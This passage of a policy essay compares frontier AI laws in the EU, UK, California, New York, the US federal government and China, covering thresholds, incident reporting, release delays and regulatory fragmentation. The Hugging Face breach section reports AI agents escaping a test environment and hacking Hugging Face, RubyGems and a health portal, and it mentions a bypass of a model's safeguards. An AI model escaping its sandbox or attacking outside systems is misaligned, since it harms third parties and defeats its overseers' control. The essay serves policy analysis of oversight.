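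| UK | No specific group; sector rules cover the firms that use models | None specific to frontier models; AISI's tests are voluntary | None specific to frontier models | None over developers | None specific to frontier models |
| California | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report; large developers also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
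| New York (from January 2027) | Same thresholds as California | Similar to California | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal | No specific group; export controls apply to American technology | None; CAISI's tests are voluntary | None | Yes, through export controls on foreign access | For a criminal breach of export controls, $1 million and 20 years in prison |
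| China | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration, if the service could influence public opinion | 4 hours for significant cyber incidents, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Yes; officials can suspend a service or block a foreign one | Depends on the law breached, for example 10 million yuan for cybersecurity, or 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover for personal data |

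Mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI is recent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU required it as of July 2025. California passed a law requiring it that September.

CSIS compared nine American, European and industry frameworks and found much agreement on method. Under nearly all of them, a developer should write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess the risks of each model and reduce them. CSIS doubts that the Americans simply copied Europe, because many of the same people and companies helped shape both sets of rules. For instance, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of one of the working groups that drafted the EU's Code and co-wrote the report on which California based SB 53.

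The frameworks agree much less about which models and harms to cover. The American state laws cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and serious crimes committed by a model. The EU also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, and its compute threshold is much lower.

### A model between two thresholds

The American developer's model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, so the developer has every duty in the upper tier if it sells the model in Europe. But that figure is only 36% of California's threshold. If the developer has never trained anything larger, SB 53 doesn't apply to it, and the RAISE Act won't apply when it takes effect in January. The UK and the US federal government set no compute threshold, and the Chinese rules apply only if the developer serves the Chinese public.

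The developer therefore has many safety duties for the model in the EU but none for the same model under the frontier law of California, where the developer is based. The developer is still subject to California's ordinary laws, such as those on privacy, negligence and misleading advertising.

Many models are in this position. According to CSIS, Epoch AI's data for May 2026 included three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. On those figures, the European threshold covers about six times as many models as the Californian one. The true numbers are probably higher, because Epoch AI has to estimate compute and leaves out models it knows too little about.

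A developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP has to follow SB 53, but the law mostly doesn't cover its smaller models. According to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, California encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but doesn't require them to.

This is a gap in California's rules but not a conflict, because nothing in Californian law prevents the developer from doing what the EU asks. Californians benefit from the European rules, because the developer tests one model, and if the tests lead it to fix a fault, it will usually fix it for everyone. But California doesn't receive the safety report that the developer sends to the AI Office, and it has no say if the developer decides to stay out of the European market and therefore skips the tests.

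When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, in 2024, he warned that small, specialised models could prove as dangerous as the most expensive ones, and that a law limited to the latter could give "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The European Commission can place a smaller model in its upper tier if it considers the model dangerous, but according to a California Assembly analysis, the state's Department of Technology can only advise the legislature to change SB 53's scope.

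Now suppose the developer improves the model with another 7 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning. SB 53 counts later training too, so the total of 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP takes the model over the Californian threshold as well. The developer can still write one safety framework that satisfies both the EU and California, but it then has to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, publish a version for California, and track two definitions of a reportable incident. The extra cost is small for a company that can afford such a training run.

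### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal security test left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two lawyers at the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI).

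The deadlines below assume that OpenAI learned of its models' involvement on 21 July. It must have known by then and probably knew earlier, so these are the latest possible dates.

| Place | Was a report due? | To whom, and by when | What could the authority order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably, though the wording leaves room for doubt | AI Office, by 26 July | Nothing until 2 August; after that, information, access to the model, new safeguards or withdrawal from the EU market |
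| UK | No | Nobody | Nothing |
| California | Arguably not | If due, Office of Emergency Services, by 5 August | Nothing; the attorney general could seek a penalty for a missing report |
| New York | No, because the RAISE Act was not yet in force | Nobody; in 2027, the new state office within 72 hours, if the law's definition covers the incident | Nothing |
| US federal | No | Nobody | No safety measures; prosecutors could open a criminal investigation |
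| China | No, because OpenAI offers no service there | Nobody | Nothing beyond blocking OpenAI's services |

If the intruders reached personal data, EU and UK data protection law could have required Hugging Face, the victim, to report the breach within 72 hours. China's four-hour deadline also applies to the operator of the network that suffers the incident. Authorities can learn of a break-in from such reports, but the victim may not know whose model was behind it.

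A drafting problem in the EU AI Act makes it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) explain in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Act's definition of a "serious incident" was written when the draft covered only AI systems with a particular purpose. Of the harms the definition lists, only serious harm to property could fit the breach, and lawyers tend to read that as physical damage. On a literal reading, OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

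The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice add serious cybersecurity breaches to the list. Neither document binds a court, but OpenAI signed the Code, and the Commission enforces the Act according to its own guidelines. Bastians and Herbosch think a court should accept the wider reading, since the reporting duty exists to tell regulators about risks they cannot see for themselves. Their argument is convincing, because it would make little sense for a chapter about frontier models to require a report when a building is damaged but not when an AI model hacks another company.

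It is also unclear whether the Act covered the models involved. The one mainly responsible was an internal model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July while the incident was under way, also took part. Bastians and Herbosch argue that Sol's involvement was enough to trigger the duty to report, and that a useful report would then have to describe the internal model too. The EU may therefore have been entitled to a report only because a model on the market was also involved.

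*欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post. He called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence". Bastians and Herbosch confirm that OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, but they don't give the date. Benifei may be right that the blog post came first, or the Office may already have had a report that it kept confidential. His complaint is fair either way, because the public and its elected representatives had only the company's account.

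The law is so vague that developers largely decide what to tell the regulator. In May, OpenAI's agents disrupted RubyGems, a public library of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI has also not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

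### Why California might have heard nothing

California was not necessarily the first government to learn of the incident, even though OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco. The state's SB 53 requires reports of four kinds of "critical safety incidents". Arnold and Llerena point out that three of them require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse, so they did not cover this incident, in which nobody was hurt.

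The fourth kind covers a model that uses deception to get round its developer's controls. The incident must also happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena find each condition debatable. The agents broke out of their restrictions, but public accounts left it unclear whether they had deceived anyone. OpenAI was testing hacking skill in a closed environment, so it probably had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because a break-in with limited financial damage falls far short of 50 deaths or a $1 billion loss.

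Under the law, a developer must judge how much an incident reveals about catastrophic risk before it has to tell anyone, but the state needs the report to make that judgment itself. New York and Illinois use the same definition, which saves developers some duplicate work but repeats the drafting mistake in all three states.

LawAI's *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions* adds that SB 53 covers only incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and that public information doesn't show whether OpenAI's internal model passed that threshold. Even when a report is due, it can be very brief. The developer has to say when the incident happened, summarise it, explain why it is reportable, and state whether the model was in internal use. The Office of Emergency Services can't demand a follow-up.

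Federal prosecutors might try to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. LawAI considers the argument for applying the act plausible but says that courts would have to resolve difficult questions about intent, since no person at OpenAI seems to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

The breach therefore mostly shows gaps in the rules. If all the duties had applied at once, OpenAI would have reported the same facts to the EU, California and New York on three different forms. That would have duplicated work, but it would hardly have been a burden after an event this serious.

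### Filling the gaps

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI saw models leaving their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. If OpenAI had been required to report near misses, a regulator could have received a warning about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the breach. No authority in the comparison clearly imposes this requirement on frontier developers.

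LawAI wants California to require developers to report near misses, and any case in which a model gets round its developer's controls or carries out a cyberattack by itself, even if no harm results. Developers can observe these events, so they wouldn't have to estimate catastrophic risk before reporting. LawAI would also apply the reporting duty to all of a frontier developer's models, including those still in training, and let the state investigate. For the EU, Bastians and Herbosch suggest that the AI Office rewrite its guidelines to cover attacks by models. They also suggest more lenient treatment for companies that report openly, as in aviation.

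Newsom has begun to move in this direction. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which he signed on 18 September, asked officials to consider a wider definition of reportable incidents, outside auditors based in the laboratories, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Two months later, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented the recommendations, which propose that the state set baseline safety standards, order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI.

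None of this is law yet, but it is a sharp change of direction. The kill switch was among the most disputed parts of the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, and CSIS observed in mid-2026 that the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan had left it out.

If California adopts these measures, it will close some gaps and create more duplication. A developer might have to satisfy Californian auditors as well as the outside evaluators that the EU's Code calls for, and report the same escape to both governments. Each side could reduce the extra work by accepting the other's paperwork. SB 53 already allows something similar within the United States. The Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and a developer that follows the federal rule also meets the state's duty. The law has no such provision for reports to the EU.

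Governments could also share the information they receive. Otherwise, the AI Office could hold a detailed report on an accident in San Francisco that Californian officials have never seen. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena recommend that the United States use this provision, though they note that some American state laws restrict what state agencies may share.

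### When obeying one law breaks another

Neither the model between the thresholds nor the Hugging Face breach involves a true conflict between countries' rules. A developer can often obey even laws with opposite aims by offering different versions of a product in different countries. For example, a Chinese company can make its chatbot refuse political questions in Shanghai and answer them in Berlin.

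The American order of June 2026 came closer to a conflict. Anthropic did not break the AI Act by withdrawing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, since the Act does not oblige anyone to sell in Europe. But Article 92 lets the AI Office demand access to a model to evaluate it, and the Office's staff are foreign nationals, whom the American order barred from access. If the Office had demanded access that month, Anthropic would have had to disobey either the Office or the US government. The problem did not arise, because the US government lifted the order on 30 June, before the Commission gained its powers on 2 August, but it could arise the next time Washington restricts a model.

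Chinese developers could face a similar problem. China's 2021 Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign law enforcement bodies without official approval. The AI Office sent its first requests for information to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to Constantin. If the Office counts as a law enforcement body, a Chinese company that keeps the requested documents in China would break Chinese law by answering without approval. If it refused to answer, it would risk a European fine. The Chinese government can remove the conflict by approving the reply, but it would then have a say in what the EU learns about a Chinese model.

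## Do European rules delay access to frontier models?

Data protection law has delayed some AI models in Europe, more often in the EU than in the UK. There is little evidence that laws written specifically for AI have done the same, though the EU could not enforce its own rules on frontier models until August 2026. That year the most serious interruptions came from the US government.

British ministers cite the risk of losing access as a reason not to legislate. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC that independent testing before release should not be legally required. He feared that Britain might require it and find it had "lost access to the frontier models", according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). He added that having rules but no companies to regulate was as bad as having all the companies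 but no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports him saying that the matter is "not as easy" as passing a law.

Officials also fear that AISI, the government's testing institute, could lose its early access to American models if the UK creates a new regulator, according to a Guardian report that Constantin cites. Developers could stop lending AISI unreleased models even if they still sold the finished versions in Britain. AISI recently found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours, and a result like that is most useful to the government while there is still time to prepare.

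Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. He is right about the law, but Reynolds was mainly predicting how developers would respond. Their past behaviour offers some evidence for judging that prediction.

### 375 releases

The main evidence comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared each model's launch in the EU and the UK with its launch in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

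| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all releases that companies delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Share of Meta's releases that it delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to a model while it led Epoch AI's capability index | 71 days, for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

GovAI found 68 delays and non-releases in all. That is roughly 11% of 375 plus 7% of 375, so a model that arrived late in both the EU and the UK seems to count twice. The researchers judged regulation to be the main cause in 56 of them. In nine, the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready.

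Meta had the highest rate of delayed or withheld releases among the four companies, which raises the average. If Meta made a quarter of the releases, for example, the other three companies together would have delayed or withheld only about 6% of theirs in the EU and 4% in the UK.

Claude 3 Opus was the only leading model to arrive late in either market. Anthropic launched it in March 2024. European firms could build products on it through the API from the first day, but people in the EU could not use it through Anthropic's own web app until May, 71 days after launch. No model since GPT-4 has led Epoch AI's index for more than about four months, so a delay of that length can take up over half of a model's time in the lead.

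Delays have become less common, so an eight-year average overstates the present problem. GovAI suggests that the companies have changed from research organisations into commercial ones, with experienced compliance staff and more to gain from selling everywhere. Regulators have also made it clearer how data protection law applies to language models.

The figures for the causes of delay are less reliable than the counts. GovAI calls its judgements tentative, and much of the public information comes from the companies. A company campaigning for looser rules has a reason to blame regulation for a delay that would have happened anyway. The sample also leaves out xAI, Mistral and all Chinese developers, and the headline percentages weight minor releases and leading models equally.

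### Why data protection law causes delays

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company handles information about identifiable people, and the UK kept a very similar law after Brexit. A developer that trains a model on people's posts needs a legal ground for doing so, and often has to assess the risks to those people first. Mistakes are hard to correct later because there is no simple way to remove one person's posts from a finished model, so it can be safer for the developer to wait if a regulator might object.

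GovAI found that training on personal data was the main difficulty. Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models, probably because faces and voices identify people easily.

Meta's experience in 2024 shows how two markets with similar laws can end up with different products. In June, the company announced that it would train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, asked it to pause. Carter's *Meta Delays AI Training in Europe Following Regulatory Concern* reports that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office did the same. Meta agreed, and soon afterwards it decided not to give the EU a version of its Llama model that could process images as well as text, calling the rules there unpredictable. IT Pro's *Meta won't release multimodal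 AI models in Europe* reports that Meta still planned to release that version in the UK.

The UK and Irish regulators had raised the same concern under nearly the same law, so the law's wording can't explain the difference between the UK and the EU. GovAI attributes the EU's higher rate of delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules. The dispute over Meta's training plans fits that explanation. Meta said in September 2024 that it would go ahead in the UK, after making it easier for users to object. The Irish regulator first sought an opinion from the European Data Protection Board and did not set out its conclusions until May 2025.

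Some of these delays may have been worthwhile. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) says that the regulator's discussions with leading technology companies led several of them to add safeguards before launching in the EU. GovAI's figures measure the delays but not what people gained from the rules. In Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, John Lidiard, a co-author of the GovAI study, says policymakers should treat delays "as a factor" when they design and apply AI rules.

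### Has the AI Act delayed anything?

According to Markeviciute, technology companies often blame late launches in Europe on the AI Act, data protection law or the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act, or any law other than data protection law, had caused a delay.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data behind that finding, and the Commission could not yet fine developers for breaking them. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the researchers warned that enforcement could create new barriers. A developer with unfinished safety documents might have launched in the EU anyway in early 2026, but may prefer to launch late now that it risks a fine.

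Anthropic and OpenAI have let the EU's cybersecurity agency test some of their most capable models since September, so the start of enforcement in August has not prevented that kind of access. But one agency's access is weak evidence about whether ordinary customers now wait longer. To find that out, someone would have to extend GovAI's count past May 2026.

### Decisions made in Washington

Developers no longer offer every new model to the public. GovAI names three models (GPT 5.5 Cyber, Claude Mythos and GPT Rosalind) that companies gave only to selected organisations in 2026, through "trusted-access" programmes. A British hospital that isn't on the developer's list can't use such a model, but its lack of access doesn't count as a delay to a public release.

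Different groups can also have very different access to the same model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes between governments that want to assess a model, independent evaluators who test its safety, and cybersecurity researchers and companies that use it for defence. A country may have good access for one of these groups and poor access for another. According to Anthropic's statement of 12 June, for example, AISI helped test the safeguards on the company's Fable 5 model in the weeks before its launch in June 2026. AISI's involvement did not protect British customers from the events that followed.

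Within days of the launch, the US Commerce Department issued an order against foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented. It arrived late on a Friday afternoon and, by Anthropic's account, did not specify the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration and thought the order unjustified, because the technique had found only minor software flaws that other public models could also find.

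Americans lost access to both models too, because the order took effect at once and, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time.

In late June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US-based companies and to federal agencies, according to Fortune (2026). For at least a few days, those organisations could use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their software while European organisations could not. Fable returned to customers worldwide on 1 July.

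Fable was unavailable for 19 days, compared with the 71 days that EU users waited for the web version of Claude 3 Opus. But the interruption was more disruptive in that customers lost a model they had already begun to use, and lost API access too. Comparing European and American launch dates would miss most of this disruption, because Americans also lost Fable. GovAI acknowledges this and suggests that American security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does.

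Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, describes a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A senior US official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". If the report is right, AISI missed its chance to test these models before release, even though Britain had no frontier regulator and no law requiring tests. Ministers announced on 12 October that their talks had secured AISI's access.

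### Would a testing law cost Britain access?

Reynolds is right that regulation can temporarily keep a model out of a market. GovAI's study gives much less support to the claim that Britain would lose access to frontier models altogether. In eight years of British data protection law, the UK never had to wait for the top model on Epoch AI's index.

Those years are also weak evidence for or against a testing law. Data protection law caused delays largely because companies could not tell whether regulators would accept how they had trained a model. A testing law could set a fixed task and period that developers could plan for. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) describes a US order of June 2026 that lets developers volunteer a model for up to a month of federal vetting before release. If Parliament required a month of testing by AISI at the same time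 as the federal vetting, British customers need not wait longer than American ones.

A testing law could be harder on developers than anything in GovAI's data, because a regulator with the power to refuse a release could keep a model out of Britain indefinitely. A developer might accept that risk to sell in the EU but not in the much smaller British market.

The events of September suggest a more likely way for Britain to lose access. If the UK had already banned the sale of frontier models that AISI had not tested, Anthropic and OpenAI could not have sold their new models in Britain while they were complying with the White House's request. If AISI received the models only when the talks succeeded, British customers would have waited nearly three weeks, plus the time AISI needed to test them. This is the strongest case for Reynolds's argument, though American government policy would have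 caused the delay as much as British law.

Parliament could reduce this risk by allowing a release if AISI had not finished its tests by a set date, or if another government had forbidden the developer to share the model. Either exception would protect British customers' access but reduce safety somewhat. The second would also let the US government decide when the British rule applied.

Officials' fear that a law would reduce AISI's early access to models is harder to assess, because GovAI studied releases, not private testing. Developers might well be less open with AISI if its findings could lead to a fine. But the September episode showed that AISI can lose access without such a law. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to protect the voluntary co-operation that AISI relies on, but also to take statutory powers.

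The government has already accepted some of the risk that Reynolds described. Seven weeks before his interview, it proposed the clause in its cyber security bill that would let ministers inspect some foreign AI developers and require them to run tests. Ministers presumably believe that those companies will keep selling to British power stations and data centres anyway.

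## Is it harmful for countries to have different rules?

Different rules do little harm when a bad product damages only the country that allowed it, but far more when one permissive country can endanger all the others, for example by letting a developer publish the weights of a dangerous model. Having several regulators also has some benefits that a single regulator could not offer.

Much of the theory comes from the history of treaties on trade, the environment and weapons. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) examines that history for lessons about AI. It compares international organisations rather than national laws, so not every point applies here. It also treats centralisation as a matter of degree. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) oversees most trade rules, while hundreds of separate agreements cover the environment.

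### The case against fragmentation

Separate regimes make people repeat work, but frontier developers can usually handle the extra work and can reduce it. For example, Anthropic uses one document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for California's SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", according to its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The company still wants a federal law to make the rules consistent across the United States.

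Duplication is probably harder on regulators than on the richest developers. Cihon and colleagues point out that each body has to pay for its own machine-learning specialists, who are in short supply. The AI Office and AISI compete for the same people with each other and with the laboratories they examine.

Separate bodies can also work against each other. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly thirty years to agree to phase them down. No comparable problem has arisen yet with frontier AI, where true conflicts between countries' rules are rare.

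Another worry is that developers will move to countries with the weakest rules. Laws that apply to any company selling in a market remove much of the reason to move, because a company that leaves Paris for Dubai must still comply with the AI Act to sell in France. Moving would help it more with training and internal use, which those laws barely cover. But developers also need chips, electricity and scarce staff, and no leading laboratory seems to have moved abroad to escape a safety law.

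Regulatory competition can weaken the rules even if no company relocates, because governments act on the fear that companies might. Jonathan Reynolds's case against a British testing law rests on this fear. Governments can also pressure each other. CSIS notes that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended limiting federal AI funding for US states with burdensome AI rules.

Cihon and colleagues describe a related practice, forum shopping, in which a state or company takes an issue to the institution most likely to favor its position. The tactic mostly works for powerful actors. For example, rich countries didn't want the UN's trade and development body to handle intellectual property, so they moved the issue to another UN agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries.

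Small states have little bargaining power alone, since a developer can ignore the threat of losing a market of five million people. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) examined 20 jurisdictions with no frontier developer of their own, including the EU, the UK, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They looked for rules, guidance and proposals on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 covered at least three of these four subjects, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions legally required developers to evaluate their models.

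Weak bargaining power is only one possible reason for a country to have few binding AI rules. Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI, but an expert told Schwab and colleagues that Japanese companies treat a ministry's guidance as an instruction. Switzerland has hardly any rules of its own, which experts attribute to its reliance on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. This saves Switzerland work, but the country has no say when the EU changes the Act.

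### Why one lax country matters more for some risks

Suppose a chatbot gives bad pension advice, and France requires its developer to fix the fault but Brazil does not. French users still get the safer version. If countries with 90% of the chatbot's users require the fix, at least 90% of users benefit, and probably more, because the developer may find it easier to fix the fault for everyone.

If a model can help an amateur make a pathogen, a country that allows the developer to publish the model's weights puts people everywhere at risk, and no later change in the law can undo the release.

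A rough calculation shows how much depends on the most permissive country. Imagine that ten countries have developers able to build such a model. In nine of them the chance of a dangerous release in a given year is 1%, and in the tenth it is 50%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (0.99^9 × 0.5) ≈ 54%.

If the nine careful countries cut their risk to zero, the total would fall only to 50%, whereas halving the tenth country's risk would lower it to about 31%.

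The numbers are invented, and real differences between countries may be smaller. A lax law matters only where somebody can build or obtain such a model, which for now mainly means the United States and China, so a gap in Maltese law does little harm. A careful country at the frontier can still gain some time, because the best open models trail the closed ones by some months. Such gaps become more serious as training gets cheaper and more countries can produce a dangerous model.

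Other risks fall between these two cases.

| Harm | Who is at risk if one country is lax | What stricter countries can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial or medical advice | Mostly that country's own users | Require safeguards in their own markets |
| Criminals using a model through its developer's API | Victims anywhere | Press the developer or its government to cut the criminals off |
| An agent that escapes during testing | Owners of computers anywhere | Strengthen their networks, and penalise the developer if their law allows it |
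| Published weights of a model that helps people make weapons | Everyone, permanently | Prepare defences, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA |

Countries can disagree about copyright or financial advice without doing each other much harm. They have much more reason to agree on minimum rules for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, especially if they host frontier developers.

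### The case for several regimes

Nobody yet knows which rules for frontier AI work, and different governments can try different ones. American states have already done this. CSIS recounts that an early version of New York's RAISE Act covered distilled models, which are small models trained on a larger model's output. Legislators later dropped that provision, perhaps because they realized that developers could make small but dangerous models in other ways. Illinois requires outside evaluations, while California only asks developers to disclose whether they used any, so officials could compare the results in a few years.

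Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, applies to this situation the theory of experimentalist governance, in which governments with no central authority to set the rules keep their own policies, watch what happens elsewhere and copy selectively. Crum thinks this suits AI because its risks are so uncertain and because much of the AI Act sets out procedures rather than fixed answers.

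However, governments can only learn from each other's different rules if they can see the results, and at present little is measured. Schwab and colleagues found that every reporting duty in their sample covers only one organisation's own models, products or services. No authority is responsible for combining the reports to see whether the same fault appears in several companies' models. The safety reports that developers send to the AI Office are also largely confidential.

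Having several regimes also offers some protection if one regulator fails or comes under an industry's influence. Industry opposition helped remove compulsory outside evaluations from the California and New York bills, but the requirement survived in Illinois and, with exceptions, in the EU's Code of Practice. With a single world regulator, one successful lobbying campaign could have removed it everywhere.

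This protection has limits. Cihon and colleagues warn that a powerful company can afford to send people to every forum, but a small charity cannot. CSIS found that largely the same companies commented on every set of rules it compared. Regulators that copy each other can also repeat each other's mistakes, as New York and Illinois did with California's definition of a reportable incident.

Governments can also move faster when they act separately. Cihon and colleagues point out that 19 countries agreed in 1947 to cut tariffs by 26% after eight months of talks, while a later round with 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut. The later round covered much more than tariffs, so the number of countries explains only part of the difference. Still, a world body would struggle to act as quickly as the British government, which set up AISI within months, or California, which passed SB 53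 a year after its governor had vetoed the earlier bill.

Cihon and colleagues thought a well-designed central body could be valuable, but a bad one could be worse than fragmentation because it would be hard to replace and might block better efforts. They recommended watching whether existing bodies' rules conflict, whether the bodies coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to.

Six years later, there is little conflict and some coordination, and the main American and European frameworks call for similar safety documents from developers. The gaps have closed much more slowly. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty to report near misses in any of the 20 jurisdictions, and eight did not require reports of serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI.

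### The Brussels effect

One jurisdiction's rules can spread without a treaty. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" because EU rules so often spread this way. Companies may apply EU rules worldwide because that is easier than running separate systems (the *de facto* effect), or other states may copy the rules into their own law (the *de jure* effect). Crum gives data protection as the best-known example. Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards globally, and the law inspired legislation in California and Brazil.

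Greenleaf warns in *EU AI Act* against confusing voluntary adoption with the legal reach of EU law. When OpenAI complies with the AI Act to sell ChatGPT in France, it is obeying a law that applies to it. If it voluntarily gives customers in Kenya the same protections, that is a *de facto* Brussels effect.

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung built on Bradford's work and set out five conditions that make companies more likely to apply EU rules elsewhere:

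- The EU market is large, and multinational companies dominate the industry.
- The EU's rules are stricter than other countries' rules in at least some respects.
- The EU has the expertise to write workable rules and the capacity to enforce them.
- Customers and companies don't leave the market when the rules raise prices or limit a product.
- Keeping separate versions for the EU and elsewhere is expensive.

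Whether a company sells the stricter version of a frontier model everywhere probably depends most on the cost of keeping separate versions. It will do so if keeping two versions would cost more than it loses by selling the stricter one outside the EU. Training a second frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but writing a second document costs very little.

Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute that depends on this difference. Christoph argues that a company can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers, so most of the Act need not spread beyond Europe. Iradukunda replies that the safety measures in the Code of Practice apply to the model itself, and that customising them for each market would be expensive. Both arguments are plausible because they concern different duties. Users outside Europe benefit if a developer trains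 a model to refuse requests about nerve agents, but they gain nothing from a confidential report that the developer sends to Brussels.

### How the predictions turned out

According to Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, also from 2022, EU lawmakers gave the Brussels effect as a reason to pass the Act quickly. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected parts of the Act to spread among both companies and states. They were most confident about companies with "high-risk" products, such as medical devices and some software for managing workers. The EU has postponed the Act's duties for these products until December 2027 at the earliest, so this forecast is still hard to test.

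They were less sure about foundation models, as people then called general-purpose models. They thought developers might design them to meet EU requirements so that products based on them would comply, and correctly noted that legislators might add specific duties.

It is hard to tell which developers follow the Code of Practice outside Europe, because a signature doesn't show how a company treats customers in, for example, Brazil. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a web page that the European Commission keeps updated, listed 21 signatories of the whole Code by September 2026. DeepSeek and Z.ai were not among them.

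Anthropic's framework offers a better clue. When the company introduced it in December 2025, it said the framework covered cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic's description also included harmful manipulation, which is in the EU's Code but not in SB 53. The company publishes this framework for everyone, so the addition looks like a small *de facto* Brussels effect, although Anthropic did not cite the EU as its reason. Much of the rest grew out of a voluntary policy that Anthropic first published in 2023, nearly two years before the Code.

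Evidence from other companies is weaker than the headlines suggest. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies, in which 47% of those citing the AI Act had their headquarters outside the EU. But only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those frameworks mentioned the Act. That leaves

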